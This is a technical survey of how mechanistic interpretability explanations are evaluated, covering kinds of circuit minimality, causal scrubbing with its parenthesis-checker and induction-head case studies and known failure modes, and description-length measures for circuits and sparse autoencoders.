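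A high necessity score can also mislead, because some heads support many tasks and ablating them destroys other behaviours as well as the one under study. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also subtract the average damage to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, one older ranking method matched the best methods on necessity for four of five tasks. After the subtraction, its score was negative on three of the five, meaning that ablating its circuits harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one. The method ranked many of the same heads near the top for different tasks.

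### Four kinds of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives four definitions of minimality, from weakest to strongest. All four assume a test that classifies each circuit as faithful or not.

Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x and y, and six components. The first component outputs y. The second and third each output x, the fourth and fifth each output 1 if x and y differ, and the sixth always outputs 0. The network's answer is 1 if an odd number of components output 1. The second and third components cancel each other, as do the fourth and fifth, so the answer always equals y.

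| Kind of minimality | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | First, second and third |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Second and fourth |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | First alone |

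All six components form a quasi-minimal circuit because removing the first breaks it, even though the sixth does nothing. The first three form a locally minimal circuit because removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together leaves the answer unchanged. The second and fourth components also compute y together, and neither can do so alone, so they form a subset-minimal circuit. That circuit is still twice as large as it needs to be, because the first component computes y by itself.

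In the two-head example, {a} and {b} pass all four tests. The circuit {a, b} fails even the weakest, because removing either head leaves a faithful circuit. All four definitions therefore accept a circuit that leaves out a working head and reject the one that includes both, because they are built on faithfulness. If researchers instead required circuits to be complete in Wang and colleagues' sense, {a, b} would be the smallest acceptable circuit.

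### The cost of finding a minimal circuit

The weakest kind of minimality takes few faithfulness checks to reach. Researchers can arrange circuits in a sequence from the whole network down to nothing, removing one component at each step. The first circuit is faithful and the last is not, so repeatedly halving the sequence finds a point where removing a single component breaks faithfulness. For a network with 1,000 components, this takes about 10 checks. Local minimality can take on the order of a million, because researchers may need to go through the remaining components again after each removal that preserves faithfulness.

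Even that doesn't ensure subset-minimality. In the network with six components, a search that removes one component at a time discards the sixth and then stops, because removing any of the other five breaks the circuit. The search therefore keeps five components, although one would be enough.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass through the components reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores aren't monotonic. For example, Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit matched the intact model more closely than the full circuit that contains it. If the error tolerance were set between the two circuits' errors, adding the remaining heads to the smaller circuit would make it unfaithful.

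Hadad and colleagues use a much stricter test to obtain monotonicity. The circuit must stay within tolerance for every input in a continuous region, and for every replacement value that inputs in a region at least as large could produce. They also assume that any mixture of activations from different inputs could be produced by a single input. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces an ablated value with the component's real one, which the circuit already had to tolerate.

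The smallest faithful circuit is harder to find. Hadad and colleagues search for it using blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest set of components that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. In the two-head example, {a, b} is a blocking set, and either head alone is enough. Conversely, the smallest set that shares a member with every faithful circuit is the smallest blocking set. Here that is {a, b}, which is also the preferred circuit under the necessity criterion.

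Finding such a selection is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case, though modern solvers often work well in practice. A search restricted to small blocking sets gives a lower limit on circuit size. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components in small image-recognition networks. In some runs, the circuit found by their one-pass search matched the lower limit, which proves that it was as small as possible.

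The experiments also show that a weaker test produces smaller circuits. For networks that read handwritten digits, checking faithfulness on sampled inputs gave circuits averaging 12.6 neurons, while proving it for a whole region of inputs gave 15.8. Only 19 percent of the smaller circuits stayed within tolerance throughout the region. The sampled search took about a third of a second per circuit and the proof about ten minutes. Current verification software can't handle the largest models.

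### Whether the smallest circuit is the true one

Hadad and colleagues note that researchers generally regard smaller circuits as easier to interpret. Being easier to interpret doesn't make a circuit more likely to be true. The best argument for linking size to truth is that each listed component is an additional claim that could be wrong, so a circuit shouldn't include components without evidence for them. This argument justifies leaving out c, which never affects the score, but not b, because restoring b alone to the ablated network brings the answer back.

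Researchers who treat the smallest faithful circuit as the whole mechanism must also assume that the network isn't redundant. Wang and colleagues thought it unlikely that training would produce two perfectly redundant modules, but they expected more redundancy when researchers study a single task or a narrow slice of the training data. Two heads may do different jobs across ordinary text and still give the same answer on the test sentences. Chen and colleagues found that the OR gates in language models typically connect backup paths for the same function.

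Redundancy also makes the smallest circuit partly arbitrary. If size means the number of components and not the information needed to describe them, a search that rewards only faithfulness and small size scores {a} and {b} equally. Chen and colleagues report that incomplete methods can return different circuits on different runs.

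## Causal scrubbing and the share of loss recovered

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality test only whether a hypothesis lists the right components. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, also tests whether the hypothesis is right about what those components compute. The researcher swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that a swap makes no difference, then measures how much the network's loss changes.

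### The procedure

Redwood Research calls the simple graph in a hypothesis the interpretation. Before mapping the interpretation onto the network, researchers can redraw the network's graph, as long as the redrawn graph gives the same output on every input in the dataset. For example, they can split one component's output into a sum of two terms.

Causal scrubbing swaps a network node's activation for its activation on another input. If the hypothesis matches the network node to a node in the interpretation, the other input must give the interpretation node the same value. Otherwise, any input can be used. The algorithm starts at the output, works back towards the inputs and makes as many swaps as the hypothesis allows.

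The network in the earlier example reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D outputs whether at least one of them is, and C is irrelevant. One run of the algorithm could go as follows.

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is yes.
2. Draw a random input on which D should also answer yes, say (8, 0, 4).
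3. On (8, 0, 4), A should answer yes and B should answer no. For A, draw an input whose first number is greater than 3, say (6, 2, 9). For B, draw one whose second number is not, say (1, 3, 5). For C, draw any input, say (2, 7, 1).
4. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 6 and take the other two numbers from an unrelated input. A then runs on, say, (6, 9, 3). B keeps its 3 and runs on, say, (4, 3, 8). C runs on (2, 7, 1).
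5. Feed the three activations to D and compare the network's answer with yes, the correct answer for the reference input.

The network receives a combination of other inputs in place of the reference input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer yes. If A also relied on the second number, the unrelated 9 could change A's activation, and over many runs the network would make more mistakes. Researchers repeat the procedure for many reference inputs and average the loss.

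When a node has several irrelevant inputs, Redwood Research takes them all from the same random example, but uses separate examples for separate nodes. If each irrelevant input came from its own example, the result would depend on whether someone drew an attention layer as one node or as eight. Redwood Research also proves that the procedure mixes inputs as randomly as possible while still giving each node combinations of values, as the interpretation describes them, that occur on real inputs. The algorithm can take a lot of compute because it follows every path through the interpretation separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the interpretation's size.

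### The formula and its baseline

The usual score compares the scrubbed loss with the losses of the intact network and a scrambled baseline:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − intact loss)

The share of loss recovered has the same form as normalised faithfulness, with losses in place of logit differences. For the baseline, researchers shuffle the correct answers and score each of the network's outputs against the answer to some other input. Scrubbing would do the same under the trivial hypothesis that the network's outputs are unrelated to its inputs.

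A shuffled network does worse than a cautious guess made with no information, because it stays confident when it is wrong. Redwood Research chose the shuffled network as the baseline because it wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses. The score can exceed 100 percent or fall below 0. Redwood Research describes it as an aid for comparing losses and says it is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

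### The parenthesis checker

The first case study used a small transformer, with three layers and two attention heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it contains as many opening parentheses as closing ones and if, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones read so far. The string "())(" meets the first condition but not the second.

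In the first hypothesis, two heads pass the result of the count test to the output, a third head passes the result of the order test, and nothing else matters. The researchers ran each count head on a random string with the same count result as the reference string, and the order head on another string with the same order result. They ran everything else on an unrelated string. The scrubbed network recovered 88 percent of the loss.

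Most of the remaining loss came from balanced strings, which averaged 1.31, compared with 0.25 for unbalanced ones. The researchers had separate evidence that the count heads also respond when a string starts with a closing parenthesis. Adding this check to the hypothesis halved the loss on balanced strings to 0.65 and raised the recovered share to 93 percent. They noted that they could not have inferred from the original 88 percent that anything was missing. The incomplete test and the better one agree on most strings, so mistaking one for the other lowers the recovered share only slightly.

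The researchers then made the hypothesis more specific. One addition described how the count heads get their information from an earlier head that calculates the proportion of opening parentheses. This version recovered 88 percent of the loss. As a control, they replaced the earlier head's output with its output on a random string, and the network still recovered 84 percent. The evidence for the earlier head's role in this path is therefore a difference of 4 percentage points.

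Another addition split the order test into separate checks at each position in the string. It recovered 77 percent of the loss at first, and 84 percent after the researchers corrected their description of the proportion the earlier head calculates. In this version, the order head receives an activation from a different string at each position, and a stray sign of imbalance at a single position can change the answer.

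| Version | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 99.99% | 100% |
| Three heads, count and order tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, with the check on the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| With the source of the count heads' information | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| With the order test split by position | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| With both additions | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |
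| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 61% | 0% |

Redwood Research expected the score to drop as the hypothesis became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. A single run of the final version combines up to 51 different inputs. The team concluded that the hypothesis was subtly wrong in several ways, either missing some paths or misdescribing some features.

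The baseline is lenient, because even a program that ignores its input scores well against it. About 26 percent of the strings are balanced, so a program that always gives "balanced" a probability of 26 percent has a loss of 0.573. The researchers pointed out after publication that this is less than half the 1.22 of their final scrubbed network. By the formula, this constant guess recovers 87 percent of the loss, compared with 72 percent for the final hypothesis. If the constant guess were the baseline, the best version would score 48 percent and the final one −113 percent.

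The researchers replied that their explanation was still meaningful, because the intact network is extremely confident and scrubbing preserves this confidence even when it makes the answer wrong. With shuffled answers, each mistake adds about 11 to the loss, as if the network gave the correct answer a probability of 1 in 60,000. The researchers expected that simply rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. The accuracies partly support them, since the final scrubbed network is right 82 percent of the time and a program that always answers "unbalanced" is right only 74 percent of the time. A colleague answered that, without a much fuller justification, they shouldn't expect anyone else to care about numbers worse than a constant guess.

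### Induction heads

The other case study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "ley" followed "urs" earlier in a text about the Dursleys, an induction head helps the model predict "ley" the next time "urs" appears. The team studied two such heads in the second layer of a two-layer language model with attention heads but no MLP layers.

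An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to decide where to attend, and then copies a value from there. In the standard account of induction, the query comes from the current word fragment, here "urs"; the key at "ley" comes from a first-layer head that has copied in the preceding fragment, also "urs"; and the value is "ley" itself.

For the baseline in this study, the team ran only the two induction heads on an unrelated text instead of shuffling the answers. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the percentages are shares of a gap of 0.053 and can't be compared with those for the parenthesis checker. The table shows the results of scrubbing each path separately and all three together.

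| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Lets queries and keys use the last three fragments | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current fragment | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
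| 5. Adds a rule for when the previous-fragment head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovers only about a third of the loss, so the induction heads must use information that it omits. The first two refinements added some of this information to the account. Most first-layer heads attend partly to the current or previous fragment, and the induction heads use these contributions. The induction heads also seem to match sequences longer than a single fragment.

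The third refinement has the highest score, but the team didn't prefer it. It recovers more loss because it lets four heads run normally, with no claim about what they do. Three of these heads mostly attend to copies of the current fragment. The fourth refinement adds this to the hypothesis by keeping only what these heads would output if they attended to the current fragment alone and swapping the rest. This lowered the score by 5 points, but the team thought the more specific claim was worth the drop. The fifth refinement deals with cases such as quotation marks, after which the head that usually attends to the previous fragment often attends elsewhere. The team regarded its rule, which only sorts positions into typical and atypical, as a rough approximation.

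Variengien also applied causal scrubbing to Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. The test separated each head's queries, keys and values and, like the original study, left the MLP layers on the circuit's paths running. One of the method's developers later described the team's results on this circuit as mediocre.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers usually don't know the true mechanism of a trained network, so they can't check whether causal scrubbing ranks hypotheses correctly. One group avoided this problem by building small graphs by hand. The first adds four digits in order. Given 4, 9, 6 and 1, for example, it calculates 13, then 19, then 20. They scrubbed this graph under 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which it might add the digits.

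Suppose the hypothesis is that the first node adds the last two digits, 6 and 1. The researcher may then replace that node's activation with its activation on 0, 2, 3 and 4, because 3 and 4 also add to 7. The node actually adds the first two digits, so this replaces 13 with 2 and gives the wrong total. The true order had a scrubbed loss of 0, and so did the hypothesis that only swapped the first two digits. For the other orders, the loss rose with the number of steps they got wrong, up to a shuffled baseline of 68.2.

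### Cancellation

The same group also found false hypotheses that recover all the loss. As with faithfulness, changes in opposite directions on different inputs can cancel in the average. Suppose the baseline loss is 2.5, the intact network has a loss of 0.5 on each of two inputs, and scrubbing changes those losses to 0.1 and 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so the recovered share is (2.5 − 0.5) ÷ (2.5 − 0.5), or 100 percent, even though the loss changed on both inputs.

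In one of the group's examples, a graph adds up a list of numbers but mistakenly adds 2 to the total, so its average error is 2. The last number is always 1 or −1. Under the false hypothesis that this number has no effect, scrubbing replaces it with a random 1 or −1. Half the time the number stays the same, and the error is still 2. In a quarter of cases a 1 becomes −1, which cancels the mistake and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter a −1 becomes 1, and the error grows to 4. The average error is therefore still 2. The shuffled baseline has an error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss.

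In a simpler case, a graph is meant to report whether two bits differ but returns only the first bit. Under the false hypothesis that it returns the second bit, the scrubbed loss is 0.5, the same as the intact loss. The group counts this as 100 percent recovered, but shuffling the answers also gives a loss of 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero and the recovered share is undefined. The example still shows that the scrubbed and intact losses can match under a false hypothesis.

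Cancellation of this kind can occur only if the intact network makes errors, since scrubbing can't improve on a loss of 0. The parenthesis checker, with a loss of 0.0003, leaves almost no room for it, but the language model in the induction study leaves more.

A hypothesis can also supply information the network doesn't have. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that is asked for one bit it can't compute. On half the inputs (easy mode), a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses. On the other half (hard mode), a correct guess would earn 10 points and a wrong one would lose 20, so the network answers "I don't know" and scores 0. Its average score is 0.25.

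Under the false hypothesis that the network gives the correct answer in hard mode and its usual guess in easy mode, a hard input whose correct answer is 1 can be replaced by another hard input with the answer 1 or by an easy input on which the network guesses 1. Scrubbing therefore replaces "I don't know" with the correct answer about half the time, which raises the average score in hard mode from 0 to 5. In easy mode the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the overall average rises to about 2.6, ten times that of the intact network. A careful researcher would be suspicious of a result this far above the original, but a smaller gain of the same kind could hide an omission elsewhere in the hypothesis.

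Something similar happened with the parenthesis checker when the researchers split the order head's input at each position into several terms and took each term from a different string. This made the hypothesis more specific, which should have lowered the share of loss recovered, but the share rose from 77 to 84 percent. Mixing terms from several strings had diluted the stray signs of imbalance that were causing errors. The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

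### Hypotheses that say too little

Two programs are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, even if they work differently. Causal scrubbing treats each node of the interpretation as a claim about what the corresponding piece of the network outputs, and doesn't test how that piece computes its output. For example, one hand-built graph compares two positive numbers by calculating 1 divided by each and checking which result is smaller. The hypothesis that it directly checks which number is larger has a scrubbed loss of 0, because the two checks always agree. In the extreme case, a hypothesis can map a single node to the whole network and describe it with a table of outputs, which recovers 100 percent of the loss without explaining anything about the mechanism.

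One of the method's developers replied that a more detailed hypothesis is at greater risk of being refuted. Someone who claims only that a network sorts a list can't be wrong about the algorithm, but if they also map each step of one algorithm to a separate node, scrubbing can refute that mapping when the network uses a different algorithm.

Greater detail doesn't always help, though. In the network with three numbers, suppose that A copies the first number, B copies the second, and D checks whether the larger of the two is greater than 3. The hypothesis that A and B do the checking is then false, but it permits replacing a 5 in A only with another number greater than 3, which never changes D's answer. The false hypothesis therefore recovers 100 percent, as does the true one, which permits swaps only between inputs with the same first number. Redwood Research acknowledges that its test is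 weaker than the hypothesis because the test depends only on which inputs count as equivalent at each node, not on the values themselves.

The dataset also limits what scrubbing can test. If two features always occur together in it, scrubbing can't show which of them a component detects. Some claims can't be tested because no other input in the dataset has the required property. The algorithm also permits a swap only when two inputs agree exactly, which doesn't suit a feature that varies continuously, such as a proportion. Redwood Research experimented with a generalised version that makes some swaps more likely than others, but left several conceptual problems open, including how to combine two hypotheses.

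### Proposed repairs

The simplest remedy for cancellation is to compare the losses input by input. In the example with two inputs, each loss changes by 0.4, so the average size of the change is 0.4 instead of 0. In the example with the list of numbers, the error changes by 2 on half the inputs, so the average is 1. Researchers at Redwood Research have also started to examine losses on individual inputs. Comparing losses this way wouldn't detect two errors that cancel on the same input.

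Another proposal is to compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the intact network's. A reader of Redwood Research's appendix imagined a network that outputs the sine of its input, tested on data for which the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that outputs the cosine has the same average squared error over a full cycle, so it recovers all of the loss while computing a different function. The reply was that researchers should choose a loss that matches their question. To explain why the network computes a sine, they should measure the distance from the sine, because the distance from 0 is relevant only to explaining why the network performs so badly.

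Comparing outputs also has drawbacks. As with faithfulness, a hypothesis can match the network perfectly while omitting two components that cancel each other out. A hypothesis would also have to reproduce random noise in the outputs, even noise that doesn't affect average performance. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain every output, but not if it is to explain why the network performs well.

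One of causal scrubbing's developers came to regret presenting it as a test that grades hypotheses, and now prefers to describe it as a way to calculate a prediction. If a hypothesis is true, making all the permitted swaps at once should leave the average loss unchanged. A changed loss counts against the hypothesis, but an unchanged loss confirms only that one prediction. This description fits the induction results better than a ranking does, because the third refinement's 91 percent and the fourth's 86 percent come from testing different predictions, and the fourth's prediction was riskier.

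Researchers could also test a hypothesis more severely by looking for the permitted swaps that make it look worst, instead of choosing among them at random. In the example with the list of numbers, always replacing the last number with 1 leaves the error at 2 for half the inputs and raises it to 4 for the other half. The average error becomes 3, and the recovered share falls from 100 to 75 percent.

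Redwood Research proposed a related scheme where an opponent adds details to the hypothesis. Scrubbing then makes only the swaps that both the original hypothesis and the additions permit. If the loss changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something that matters. The scheme would expose the false hypothesis about the guessing network, because an opponent could add that the network behaves differently in hard mode. Redwood Research did not solve the case where the two sides redraw the network's graph in incompatible ways.

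### Use since 2022

A few months after the case studies, one of the developers of causal scrubbing wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the percentages of loss recovered. In a later review, the same developer said the results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. The developer still considered the score the most reasonable one available, but thought researchers should judge the final explanation by what they can do with it, such as finding inputs that make the network fail.

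Recent publications still present causal scrubbing as a standard test. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes it as a way to check whether a hypothesised structure is sufficient to explain a behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names causal scrubbing and interchange intervention, which belongs to the theory of causal abstraction, as the two popular ways to verify a circuit's causal role.

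Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) drew on causal scrubbing in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, but used a less demanding test. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be 0, so that each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when they mean-ablated everything else. They acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing.

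Gao and colleagues also used one of their explanations as the developer had recommended. It concerns a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. According to their explanation, the circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and chooses two brackets if the average is high enough. If so, a longer list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unablated model did fail in this way on longer lists.

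## Description length as a measure of simplicity

A complete list of every multiplication and addition that a network performs would explain almost nothing about the network, even though it would have a perfect faithfulness score of 1 and recover all the loss under causal scrubbing. It would recover all the loss because it fixes the exact value of every activation and so permits only swaps that change nothing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a small language model with 67 million parameters (the numbers set in training, mostly weights). At 16 bits each, the parameters alone take up about a billion bits, and nobody could learn from reading them how the model chooses its next word.

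No explanation can fit a network better than a full trace of its computation, so fit alone never gives a researcher a reason to prefer a shorter explanation. Researchers usually address this by penalizing longer explanations.

### Parts, bits and programs

The three measures of simplicity that Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish can give very different values for the same object. One example is a table of a million bits produced by a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a short starting number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. The table counts as one part, but writing it out entry by entry takes a million bits. The shortest program that prints it needs only the generator and the seed, which take perhaps a few thousand bits.

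Counting parts is the crudest of these measures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it slippery because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and because it treats very complex and very simple entities alike. For example, a hypothesis that names one neuron has the same number of parts as one that names a whole layer.

Counting bits requires a code, which is a rule for turning explanations into strings of 0s and 1s. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count the bits relative to a background theory that the writer and reader already share, so an explanation can mention an attention head without defining it.

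*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then halts, on a fixed machine that can run any program. No procedure can calculate this length for every object, so researchers usually have only upper limits. The measure also leaves out the computation needed to find and run the program. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system whose large network was trained using only the rules of the game and a training algorithm, both of which are short. The shortest program that prints the network's weights may be little more than the training script, which doesn't explain how the network picks a move. For these reasons, researchers who score explanations by length mostly count bits in a code they have chosen.

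### The two-part formula

The minimum description length principle, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* traces to Rissanen in 1978, combines length and fit in one number:

description length = bits for the hypothesis + bits for the data given the hypothesis

When the hypothesis is an explanation of a network, the data can be the network's outputs on a set of inputs. A sender knows the outputs, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the hypothesis, then whatever corrections the receiver needs to recover the actual outputs. If an output has probability p under the hypothesis, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. A confident prediction therefore takes almost no bits to correct if it is right, but many if it is wrong.

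Useful explanations lie between the full trace, which has an enormous first term and a second term of 0, and an empty hypothesis, for which the reverse is true.

Any numbers in a hypothesis also need a level of precision. More digits lengthen the hypothesis but may shorten the corrections. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), which applies the principle to formulas fitted to data, chooses the precision of each number to make the total as short as possible. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that for models as large as neural networks, the choice of precision itself affects the trade-off.

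Suppose hypothesis A takes 200 bits to state and needs 900 bits of corrections, while hypothesis B takes 500 bits to state and needs 550 bits of corrections. B has the shorter total, 1,050 bits against 1,100, because its extra 300 bits of detail eliminate 350 bits of corrections.

### Dependence on the language

B's advantage can disappear when the language changes. For example, B might use clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit. The first language has a symbol for this operation, but in a second language B's description has to include a definition, which adds 100 bits. A doesn't use the operation, so its description stays the same length.

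| Hypothesis and language | Hypothesis | Corrections | Total | Total with twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, either language | 200 | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| B, first language | 500 | 550 | 1,050 | 1,600 |
| B, second language | 600 | 550 | 1,150 | 1,700 |

In the second language A wins by 50 bits, although neither the network nor the fit of either hypothesis has changed.

The invariance theorem limits this problem for Kolmogorov complexity. As Finzi and colleagues state it, the shortest programs for an object in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, which depends on the languages but not on the object. This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for one language in the other and put it in front of any program. If each interpreter takes 2,000 bits, the length of an object's shortest program can change by at most 2,000 bits between the languages.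 So if one explanation's shortest program is more than 4,000 bits shorter than another's in one language, it must also be shorter in the other, since each length can shift by up to 2,000 bits. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a difference of 50 bits.

More data can settle some of these cases. If the researcher tests twice as many inputs and each hypothesis fits the new ones as well as the old, the corrections double in length but the hypotheses stay the same length. B then has the shorter total description in both languages. More data favors B only because B fits better than A. Two hypotheses that make identical predictions need the same corrections however much data there is. This is true of the two earlier programs, one of which checks each of two numbers while the other finds the larger. If the data consist only of outputs, the choice between these programs depends on whether "or"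 or "larger of" is shorter in the language used.

The theorem also doesn't apply to ordinary codes, which aren't general-purpose languages. For a layer with a million weights, of which only 1,000 are nonzero, a code that lists every weight at 8 bits uses 8 million bits. A code that lists only the nonzero weights uses about 28,000, with 20 bits for each weight's position and 8 for its value. The gap grows with the size of the layer, so no constant limits it.

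A researcher could invent a language that gives a favoured hypothesis a one-symbol name. Description lengths are therefore informative only if researchers choose the language before they compare the hypotheses. A small difference in length is more convincing if the same hypothesis has the shorter description in several reasonable languages.

### Autoencoders scored by description length

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied the minimum description length principle to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers usually want as few active features as possible on each input because they assume sparser descriptions are easier to interpret. At the extreme, the dictionary has a separate entry for every input, so each description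 has only one active feature but reveals no structure shared between inputs.

Ayonrinde and colleagues instead count the bits needed to send the active features. Each feature takes B bits for its strength and log₂ D bits to identify it among D dictionary entries, so a description with L₀ active features takes about L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits. They compare three descriptions of one layer of GPT-2, using 7 bits for each strength. The table gives the number of bits per token (the fragment of text at one position).

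| Description | Active numbers | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but they seem to have multiplied the 7 bits for strength by the 1,999 bits needed to identify the entry, whereas their formula adds them. With addition, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, but its lead over the sparse extreme is much smaller than in the published figures. It is also the only inexact description of the three. It captures 93 percent of the variance in the activations, and the comparison leaves out the bits needed to correct its errors.

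The formula also leaves out the dictionary, because the sender transmits it only once. The autoencoder's dictionary has 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. Using it saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the raw activations, so the savings would match the dictionary's size after about 34,000 tokens. The dictionary in the last row could never save as many bits as it takes to send, since it has more entries than any dataset has texts. The strongest objection to that extreme is therefore the size of its dictionary, which the formula omits. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also leaves out the autoencoder's parameters, treating them as shared infrastructure.

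Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error. Very wide autoencoders learned features that looked like whole digits, and narrow ones learned small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned strokes that could appear in several digits, which the researchers considered the most meaningful decomposition.

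The sparsest way to divide up features can also differ from the one with the shortest description. Suppose features A and B are each present on 20 percent of inputs. An autoencoder can represent them with two dictionary entries, or split them into three entries for "only A", "only B" and "both". The table applies Ayonrinde and colleagues' formulas to this case and to their example of animals and birds, where animals are present on 20 percent of inputs and birds on 10 percent.

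| Features present | Dictionary | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, independent | A; B | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| | Only A; only B; both | 0.36 | 1.51 |
| A and B, together on 18% of inputs | A; B | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| | Only A; only B; both | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Animals, half of them birds | Bird; other animal | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| | Animal; bird, sent only if animal | 0.30 | 0.92 |

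Sparsity favours the three-way split in both cases, while description length favours it only when A and B usually occur together. For animals and birds, sparsity favours two separate features, but description length favours the hierarchy.

These results also depend on the code. In the first four rows, the sender encodes each feature separately. A code that uses the presence of A to predict B would need 0.95 bits for the two original features when they usually occur together, slightly fewer than the split dictionary needs. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify encoding features separately by arguing that people can understand a set of features only if each one makes sense without reference to the others. Their code therefore contains an assumption about what people find easy to understand.

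Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used description length to test whether each concept corresponds to a single direction in activation space. They grouped directions into blocks, so that a concept could vary in several ways while it was active. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

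### Compositional interpretability

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) extend the two-part formula to explanations of a network's mechanism in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. The hypothesis is an account of the parts and how they connect, and the data are what the network computes. Because researchers know every weight exactly, Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it, rather than simply minimising the total.

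This change can reverse a choice as easily as a change of language can. If researchers allow up to 600 bits of corrections in the earlier example, they reject A and choose B in both languages. If they allow 1,000 bits, both hypotheses qualify, and they choose A in both languages because it is shorter. The threshold determines the choice here, so researchers need to justify it.

Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers, to within the allowed error. The description "a mathematical function" is true and short, but it fails this requirement.

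An explanation's length can be divided into two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the components and their connections. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to relate those components to concepts a person already has, so it depends on the person. The sum is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation.

Their worked example is a classifier that takes 64 inputs and scores two animals and two colours. It can be drawn as a single table of weights, as two branches that share an intermediate result, or as two separate branches. Describing each weight takes 8 bits, and describing each box or wire in the diagram takes 16. The last column shows the totals if each box or wire takes 80 bits instead.

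| Description | Boxes and wires | Weights | Bits at 16 each | Bits at 80 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single table | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,288 |
| Branches with a shared result | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,464 |
| Separate branches | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,320 |

Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact bit values matter less than the direction of the difference, but the single table becomes the shortest description at a value of 80 bits. Only the comparison between the two branched versions holds at every value, because separating the branches removes both a connection and some weights.

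With the original bit assignments, separating the branches saves 80 bits of representation complexity. By the parsimony criterion, restructuring a network improves the explanation exactly when it saves at least as many bits of representation complexity as it adds in interpretation complexity. If the new components were 100 bits harder to relate to human concepts, the explanation would get worse. Gauderis and colleagues argue that the new components here are no harder to interpret, but they don't quantify this.

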